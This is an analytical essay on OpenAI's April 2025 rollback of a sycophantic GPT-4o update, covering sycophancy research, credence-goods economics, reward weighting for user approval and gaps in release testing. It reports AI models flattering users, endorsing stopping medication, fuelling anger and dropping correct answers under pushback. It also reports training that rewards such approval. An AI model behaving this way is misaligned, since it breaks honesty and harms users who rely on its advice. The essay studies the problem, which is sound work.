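# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as a test of market correction

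## Sycophancy, and what a market needs in order to correct a product

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so openly that the company began restoring the previous one the following Monday (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick" and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication, according to user reports collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. No court or regulator ordered the withdrawal, so the episode tests how far customers and critics can get a company to repair a faulty AI product when the law does not require it.

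### What the word covers

The dictionary definitions of sycophancy gathered in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mostly describe insincere praise of rich or powerful people by someone who hopes to gain from it. Researchers who study chatbots define sycophancy by conduct, not motive. They use the word to mean, roughly, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them.

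Studies of sycophancy share that broad idea but measure quite different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting political views they already held, and failing to question how they framed a request for advice.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines the factual kind exactly. Sycophantic agreement occurs when y = c although y* ≠ c, where c is the user's claim, y the model's response and y* the correct answer. The researchers count only cases where the model gives y* to a neutrally worded question, since otherwise they would mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They treat sycophantic praise, or direct flattery of the user, as a separate behaviour.

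Much of what people ask a chatbot has no correct answer to check against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for general affirmation of the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. For example, a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies that the user did what was right for them. This reply flatters the user while contradicting what they said, so a test for agreement would not flag it as sycophantic.

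A market's ability to correct sycophancy depends mainly on whether users can recognise it. Sycophancy is overt when the user recognises the flattery or agreement as excessive, and subtle when the user takes flattery, agreement or one-sided advice for honest help.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to quit her job next week and put her savings into a café, and asks what it thinks. An overtly sycophantic chatbot calls the plan brilliant, tells her that few people have her courage and urges her to resign today. A subtly sycophantic one calmly says that a café would suit her experience, lists some advantages of starting soon and offers to draft the resignation letter, but never asks how many months her savings would last. She gets the same bad advice from both, but only the first chatbot's obvious flattery gives her a reason to distrust it.

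Whether a reply seems like flattery depends as much on the reader as on the text, so a reply that makes one person wince may seem fair to another. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes a related distinction between explicit affirmation (direct positive evaluation) and implicit affirmation (validating the user, accepting their framing, avoiding direct disagreement). Explicit praise is probably easier to spot, but a user who thinks well of her own work may take it for an accurate assessment.

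A chatbot can be subtly sycophantic without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as biasing the data people see, whereas hallucination introduces falsehoods. In the paper's experiment, participants tried to work out a hidden rule, which was that the numbers were even. Of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the rate among those who worked with an ordinary GPT chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one the researchers had told to supply confirming evidence.

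### How a company trains, tests and adjusts a chat model

A chat model begins as a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. At this stage it can continue a passage, but it makes a poor assistant. OpenAI describes two further steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company's system scores them, and the model is adjusted to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely.

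Such a score is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their weights shape the resulting model.

Companies learn what users like from signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and return visits. A company can use these signals as a reward in training. It can also use them to decide whether a finished model is ready for release, by running an A/B test that gives some users the new version, leaves others on the old one, and compares their behaviour. The test can show that users clicked approvingly and came back, but not whether an idea they asked about, such as the café, was a good one.

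A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. Changing it is the quickest way to alter a model's behavior because it requires no retraining, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's on the Sunday night before the rollback. The effect can be large. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts and then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. The model scored 81.9% when instructed to put accuracy above agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when instructed to agree and validate.

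### What has to happen before a market repairs anything

Market correction occurs when a seller fixes a product defect because customers complain, leave or threaten its reputation, rather than because the law requires it. The standard terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's product gets worse, its customers can stop buying (exit) or protest (voice). Exit hurts the firm, but the firm learns little from it about what went wrong. Voice is more informative, though it takes effort and the firm may ignore it. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the firm then stops hearing their complaints.

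Either response comes in the middle of a longer sequence:

1. Users notice the defect.
2. They dislike it.
3. They complain or leave, in numbers or with a prominence that the seller cannot overlook.
4. The seller traces the cause.
5. The replacement lacks the defect.

If any of these conditions fails, the product stays as it was or one faulty version replaces another. The last condition is easy to neglect, but a company that restores an earlier version corrects the defect only if that version was free of it.

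### Goods that buyers cannot judge

How readily users notice a defect depends on the kind of product. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, whose quality they learn through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. A buyer finds out that a wine is bad by drinking it, and chooses another next time.

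Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which are hard to judge even after use. Car repair is the stock example. If the car runs after a mechanic replaces a part, the owner still cannot tell whether the part needed replacing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Department of Transportation survey estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians and their families could presumably tell when an operation was unnecessary.

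Ordinary commercial pressure may do little in such markets. In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment with 936 participants, buyers had a problem that needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, but only sellers knew which. Sellers chose what to provide and what to charge. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to efficiency. Letting them choose among several sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often provided too little. Liability, a rule that obliged sellers to provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem, helped most. In earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, by contrast, reputation and competition both raised efficiency.

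Theorists disagree about how widespread the problem is. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled a competitive market and found no equilibrium without fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer are more hopeful. In their model, prices give experts a reason to be honest if three strict conditions hold: customers are alike, it makes sense for the same expert to diagnose and treat a problem, and buyers can either verify what they received or rely on a liability rule.

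A chatbot's answer belongs to both categories. Its tone is an experience good, since a reader can judge gushing immediately. The soundness of its advice is closer to a credence good, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe as a service whose quality the buyer often cannot verify even after consuming it. If the café closes within a year, its owner still won't know what a franker assistant would have told her, or whether she would have listened. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) had already applied the concept of credence goods to language models, but to billing rather than advice.

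The comparison with the garage is inexact in two ways. A dishonest mechanic knows that the old part was sound, whereas OpenAI had no release test that tracked sycophancy and says it did not catch the problem before launch. People may also well enjoy being told that they are right, while no motorist enjoys paying for a gearbox he did not need.

### Users who like the defect

That enjoyment makes the second condition, dislike, harder to meet, even when users notice the sycophancy. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again. The responses also left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. However, participants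 gave these ratings after brief exposure. Someone who loses a friend by following sycophantic advice might later rate it differently, if she connects the loss to the advice.

Other evidence suggests that users' appetite for sycophancy has a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who got a more sycophantic version of a model rated it 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. These effects are tiny, and they concern only sycophancy beyond the ordinary model's level. They are also what one would expect if companies had already set their models to the level users prefer. Naveed and Fain also tested an assistant instructed to put accuracy first. Their participants rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the default, and rated openly sycophantic assistants no higher than the default.

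Customers with those tastes would punish a company for sudden gushing and also for unusual candour. A company that served them perfectly would settle on the amount of flattery they like, which may not be compatible with good advice. When users neither notice nor mind the flattery, they don't complain, and the company takes their thumbs-up clicks and return visits as evidence that the model has improved.

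### Three readings of the rollback

One reading is that customers and public criticism do correct such defects. The speed of events supports this. Users objected within days, and OpenAI reversed a release that had done well in its own tests. It thanked those who had spoken up and promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. If this reading is right, the most damaging forms of sycophancy should get attention first, whether or not they make good screenshots, and the improvement should last through later models because customers would punish a relapse.

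A less comfortable reading is that the market corrects only flattery obvious enough for users to notice. During the backlash, Goedecke argued in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people were objecting to how badly the new GPT-4o flattered them, not to sycophantic AI in general. It came on too strong and broke the illusion, at least for "jaded AI-familiar engineers". He acknowledged that only OpenAI knew how its wider user base was responding, and thought it plausible that the average user loved the validation. Georgetown Law relays expert warnings about more skilful sycophancy that would be harder to detect. On this reading, less visible defects should take longer to repair. Subtler sycophancy should survive the rollback, and customers should reward it with good ratings, continued use and perhaps protests when a company removes it.

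The market may deserve little of the credit for the rollback. Before the release, users in OpenAI's A/B test had seemed to like the new model, while some of the company's expert testers felt, more accurately, that something was slightly off. Perhaps, then, OpenAI withdrew the model because of embarrassment in front of journalists and fellow engineers, together with employees' own sense of what the product should be. OpenAI says only that it spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and does not say which of them decided the matter. Reputation is partly a market force, because a paying customer who posts an absurd conversation is using voice in Hirschman's sense, but the esteem of peers and the conscience of staff are not market forces. If they caused the rollback, corrections should follow press coverage and internal dissent more closely than ratings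 or cancellations. Corrections should also sometimes happen against users' wishes, and they should weaken when attention moves on or the people concerned leave.

The April 2025 rollback cannot settle the question alone, because the update was both conspicuous and potentially harmful, and all three readings predict a quick reversal in such a case. Their predictions differ when a model does harm that is hard to notice, or when users like the behavior that harms them.

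## How training on user approval produced a flattering model

Researchers had described the problem years before OpenAI ran into it. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested that an AI trained on people's judgments could learn to exploit them by producing flawed or wrong work that its evaluators liked. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models questions from users who had first stated their views. The models tended to answer in line with those views, and larger models did so more. Like Cotra, Perez's team suspected that the people rating the answers were part of the cause.

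Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

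Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the training data. A company that trains a model on human preferences usually shows raters two answers to the same prompt, records which one they pick, and trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict their picks. The preference model's score becomes the reward signal. The researchers took 15,000 such comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Even the strongest feature changed the chance of a pick by only about six percentage points, though, and raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy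 increased and others decreased.

By the end of 2023, anyone training a chatbot could have read that human ratings reward a model for both agreement and truth. The model's behaviour depends on how strongly each is rewarded, and OpenAI's explanation of the April 2025 update mostly describes a change in that balance.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between the model's launch in May 2024 and the rollback. When preparing such updates, its engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate the result. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment", published four days after the rollback began, was that each may have added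 to the sycophancy once they were combined.

The change OpenAI described most fully was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal made sense because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so it also encouraged agreement. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

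OpenAI wrote that, as well as flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One would expect roughly this range of behaviour from a model rewarded for approval, since an angry user may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that echoes their anger.

An invented example shows how much the weight on approval can matter. Suppose a model can give one of two answers to the woman who wants to quit her job and open a café. The candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.5 on approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The company gives approval a weight of w and the primary reward a weight of 1 − w, so the total reward is 1 − 0.5w for the candid answer and 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering one. Both answers start out equally likely, and training makes the probability of each proportional to exp(total reward/0.1).

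| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 69% |

Users' tastes are the same in every row, and only the company's weighting differs. Raising that weighting from 0.3 to 0.6 makes flattery the usual answer instead of an occasional lapse.

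By the same arithmetic, changes that look harmless one at a time could together produce a bad model. Suppose two teams each propose a change that raises w by 0.25, starting from zero. Either change alone takes the flattering share from 2% to 12%. Both together take it to 50%, compared with about 22% if the two effects simply added.

Outsiders cannot check whether anything like this happened at OpenAI. The company did not publish the weight of the thumbs reward, the clicks behind it or the nature of the primary reward. It also did not report the results of retraining the model with a single change left out, which would be the obvious way to find the cause. Its explanation is plausible and fits the earlier research, but the company reached it within a week, and no one else had the data.

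### What a published experiment adds

Meta's researchers have published the kind of numbers that OpenAI withheld. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward. They produced three versions of a chatbot, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts, and kept the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from the public.

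The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version without the new reward, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Most visibly, the chatbot became more positive and "bubbly". Its helpfulness scores fell, more so at the higher weight, while its safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. Over-optimised models also started ending with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often leave a heart after a warm goodbye. The heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals as well, since people seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down.

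Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and the heart reaction they studied is more affectionate than a thumbs-up. But their experiment supports the central step in OpenAI's account, which is that adding a reward for one-click approval can change a model's manner and make it somewhat less helpful, even when the older rewards keep their nominal weights. They also report correlations that help explain why a company would want such a reward. Users whose share of thumbs-up clicks on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 5% better odds of still being active in the second week, and for hearts the figure was 8%.

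Training a model too hard on predicted approval can even reduce actual approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot trained to be engaging. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for a typical successful version. Yet when real users tried it, engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had trained the chatbot past the point where the reward model's scores were reliable, and they decided to treat any win rate above 65% as a warning. Something similar might explain why OpenAI's April model became more flattering than many users like, though OpenAI has not said so.

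### The uncertain part played by memory

OpenAI was least sure about the effect of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and stored facts about the user. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Later research makes it more plausible that memory contributed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models messages from invented users who made doubtful claims about facts, morals or themselves. They counted only cases where the model agreed with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini,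 a smaller relative of the model that OpenAI withdrew. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models seem to have responded to who the user was and not merely to the extra text.

The effect shrank to 3.87 points when a long conversation about maths, science and coding came between the profile and the message. Real memories are often incomplete and out of date, which may weaken the effect further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result shows that memory can increase sycophancy without any change in training, but it doesn't measure how much memory increased it in April 2025.

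### Paired choices and GPT-4o's longer history

In OpenAI's account, the thumbs reward appears to be a new addition that spoiled otherwise sound training. But in December 2025, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the longer text of their article, which Low (2025) reposted on a blog in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, the practice began before the model's launch.

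According to people who worked on the model, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions that relied heavily on it were not much better at science or reasoning. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one in LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one, it did far better than the company expected. One person said the method produced a "wow" bump in daily active users. Engineers kept using these choices to train later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

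Asking users to choose between two answers measures what they like more cleanly than thumbs ratings do. Thumbs ratings are optional, and users usually don't give them; in Meta's chatbot, only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. A thumbs-down is also ambiguous, because the answer may have been wrong or merely unwelcome. With a paired choice, the company decides when to ask, and one user compares two answers to the same prompt, so differences in topic and mood largely cancel out. When one answer is candid and the other flattering, the choice is also a cleaner measure of how much users like flattery.

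The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI called the thumbs reward "additional" and so may already have been using other signals from users. In its post, OpenAI mentions side-by-side preferences only as something it checked when testing a finished model. If the Journal's sources are right, such preferences had been shaping GPT-4o for about a year by April 2025.

In that case, the April update was a particularly large step in a direction the company was already taking, and the rollback could undo only that step. Paired choices probably helped shape the version OpenAI restored, too. The Journal's sources are anonymous and OpenAI has published nothing that settles the matter, but their account fits a December 2025 memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff for "better use of user signals". OpenAI says it has adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too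 much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review.

The Journal's report casts some doubt on the idea that customers will correct sycophancy. Users' clicks, their choices between paired responses and the growth in daily use all seem to have given the company reason to continue, while the early warnings the Journal describes came from staff.

### When training amplifies agreement

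*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when a preference for agreement in the training data will make a model more sycophantic. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the general name for training a model on people's ratings.

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward. Training tries to raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it began. The ideal solution is

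π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β measures optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes towards high-scoring answers. (The café example used this formula with β = 10.) Finally, let g(x, y) equal 1 if the answer endorses a false belief that the user has expressed, and 0 otherwise.

Their first theorem gives the exact change in sycophancy on a prompt:

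E_β[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z.

E₀[g] is the rate of sycophancy before training, E_β[g] is the rate after training, and Cov₀ is the covariance across the answers the starting model would give. Training increases sycophancy exactly when sycophantic answers have a higher average value of exp(βr) than the others. In the café example with w = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.19, the rise from 50% to 69%. The change also depends on how evenly the starting model's answers were split between endorsing the false belief and not endorsing it. If it almost never endorsed the belief, training has very little to amplify.

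The second theorem is about gentle training. If the covariance between g and the reward itself, averaged over prompts, is positive,

E_x[Cov₀(g, r)] > 0,

then there is some β₀ > 0 such that sycophancy increases for every β between 0 and β₀. For a single prompt, this means that if sycophantic answers earn more reward on average, even slight optimisation will make them more common. More pressure can then make matters much worse. With w still at 0.6, raising β from 10 to 50 takes the flattering share from 69% to 98%.

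The second theorem does not cover strong optimisation, where average scores can mislead. Because exp(βr) grows so fast, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones. A company might therefore check that candid answers score higher on average, optimise strongly, and still end up with a more sycophantic model.

Shapira and colleagues trace the learned reward to raters' choices. Companies commonly assume that the probability of a rater picking one answer over another is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two answers' rewards. On that assumption, the learned reward favours agreement if and only if the average log-odds of raters picking an agreeing answer over a correcting one are above zero. If raters pick the agreeing answer 52% of the time in nine pairings and the correction 99% of the time in a tenth, agreement wins nine of the ten. But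 the strong preference in the tenth outweighs the slight ones in the other nine, so the average log-odds are about −0.39 and the reward favours correction.

The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the researchers also tested it on publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement but reduced it on the rest, which were the majority, so optimisation does not inherently make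 a model sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a rater may favour an agreeing answer because she holds the mistaken belief herself, which is most likely when she also wrote the prompt. They therefore expect ratings from the prompt's own author to produce more sycophantic models than ratings from a stranger, though they did not test this. The conjecture is relevant to ChatGPT because its thumbs ratings and paired choices both come from the person who asked the question, whereas a professional rater has no personal stake in the answer.

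### How strongly people favour agreement

The mathematical argument depends on raters favouring agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much they do in three public datasets, and found a weaker preference than the usual story implies. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had analysed, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (later called LM Arena), and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries. Most often the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

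They conclude that human feedback does not teach flattery in any simple or general way. That seems fair for the three datasets as a whole, but Chatbot Arena deserves the most attention here because its voters are real users choosing between two answers to their own prompts. This is the nearest public counterpart to the paired choices the Journal described. When those users made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, their preference for the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. The preference was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, and raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. In Chatbot Arena, the preference was also about twice as large when the stakes were high as when they were low.

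This pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but it is weak evidence for it because the datasets also differ in their prompts, raters and instructions to raters. If ChatGPT's users resemble Chatbot Arena's, OpenAI was collecting preferences from people who especially liked agreement in personal disputes, where a candid answer might have been most useful.

A company could use another AI to grade answers instead, but that AI's grading can also favour flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rules for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts.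 The researchers then trained a small model on each set of rules, and another on rules that favoured the opposite value. In all 20 pairs, the model trained for the attractive value agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of 2.95 percentage points. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

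## Why the release tests let the update through

OpenAI tested the April update in several ways before releasing it, and most of the results were good. Its post-mortem describes what the tests measured. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the source for much of what happened inside the company. The New York Times article is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

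Engineers reportedly made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different recipe, and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some users, and the version that did best came to be called HH.

### Benchmarks and safety tests

Offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of prompts, without any users. OpenAI's tests covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model. The update's results "generally looked good", even on the tests of behaviour. OpenAI has not published those tests, so outsiders cannot tell how a sycophantic model did well on them. Perhaps the grading rewarded warmth, as the AI-written rules for supportiveness did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study.

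The safety evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users trying to do direct harm. OpenAI also tested the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For its most capable models, it added checks for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. But flattery mostly harms people who have no bad intentions and ask for nothing forbidden, and tests built around malicious users don't include them.

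In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica Hullman (2025) called it naive to treat a model's personality as separate from its safety, since people had long discussed how chatbots might persuade users of false things. She acknowledged that the effects of a change in tone are harder to foresee than the effects of giving out specific dangerous information. That difficulty excuses OpenAI for not predicting every consequence, but it doesn't explain why the company had no test for a fault it had already described in writing.

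### The missing sycophancy test

The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dated 11 April, two weeks before the release, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It tells the assistant to act as "a firm sounding board" and not as a sponge that doles out praise, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The assistant may say what it likes about the poem, but it breaks the rule if it never mentions the pattern.

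Rules this concrete are fairly easy to turn into tests. An engineer could ask each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users becoming emotionally reliant on models, but the company had not included that work in its release checks.

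Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already developing sycophancy tests, and that some AI experts were astounded it did not yet have any. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, probably the test by Ethan Perez's team.

A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asked what the company would have found if it had run one. That depends partly on the test. Perez's test measured agreement with the user's opinions, whereas the update's most conspicuous fault was extravagant praise. Even if the score had been bad, OpenAI might well have treated it like its existing evaluations for hallucination and deception, which it used more to track progress than to block launches.

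### What the testers noticed

Before each launch, some of OpenAI's experts spend a good deal of time talking to the new model, which the company calls a "vibe check". The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well, but they also rely on taste. Their job is to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests miss.

According to OpenAI, some testers of the update said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while.

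A more specific warning came from Model Behavior, the team that did the vibe check. The team was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and had helped make the chatbot warmer. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

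Both accounts could be accurate. The Slack channel may have held the discussions that OpenAI mentions, while the formal test reports mentioned only tone. Over-the-top validation is partly a matter of tone, so colleagues could have recorded a complaint about it that way. But each side also had reasons to remember events its own way. A vague warning makes OpenAI's decision look more forgivable, and employees speaking months after a public embarrassment may recall their doubts as sharper than they were. The dated messages would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not released them.

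The accounts also seem to differ on the order of the tests. OpenAI lists the A/B test last among its checks, but the Times describes the vibe check as coming after users had already preferred HH. If the Times is right, the testers were objecting to a model that their colleagues already had good reason to consider a success.

### What users preferred

OpenAI's post-mortem says only that the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the update's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account says how many people took part, how long the test lasted or how large the difference was.

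Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, joined OpenAI in 2022 to help it develop products that would make money. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial, because colleagues who cared about impressive research asked why it would matter whether people used the chatbot. By April 2025, when he was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. According to the Wall Street Journal article that Low reposted, staff could follow GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards and heard about it in company meetings.

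In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI defends using return visits as a measure. It says it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people get done what they came to do, and that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable for many tasks, since a programmer whose code keeps failing will try another chatbot. But someone who asks for advice about her marriage may come back because the advice was good or because it was pleasant to hear, and a return rate counts both as success.

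Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributed the April update to a simple error in training and evaluation, and wrote that people who train model behaviour at the leading labs did not have user retention "remotely on their radar". He may be right about the trainers, but a company can still select for retention if the people who choose among finished models look at return rates.

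*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a LessWrong essay, argues that if a company releases only the updates that raise retention, changes that keep users around will accumulate, whether they work by helping people or by agreeing with them. The essay describes this pressure as weak, because each test supplies only one bit of information (release or don't), and says it had probably not shaped models much by the time it was written.

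Even weak selection can add up. Suppose a company tests five candidates whose flattery and A/B scores each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the top scorer will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in A/B score, and so 0.58 above the mean in flattery. If each new set of candidates starts from the last winner and varies as much as the one before, five rounds would raise flattery by 2.9 standard deviations. OpenAI has not published the true correlation, which might be much lower. In April, the A/B test also gave OpenAI a reason to release a model whose training had already rewarded users' approval.

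### The decision to launch

The accounts agree on the decision itself. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though it had done well in evaluations and an A/B test. OpenAI released it because the users who had tried the model liked it, and a week later called this "the wrong call".

Lambert estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them good, and found it understandable that researchers would trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. New models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and companies release them anyway. Many programmers, for instance, thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because it hallucinated and behaved strangely. Hullman doubted that experts have a stable sense of what personality is suitable, or that this sense reveals much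 about how risky an update is.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, argued that testers should have a veto, so that anyone who wanted to launch over their objections would have to persuade them first. At the very least, he argued, a company should not release a model that feels wrong if it doesn't know why.

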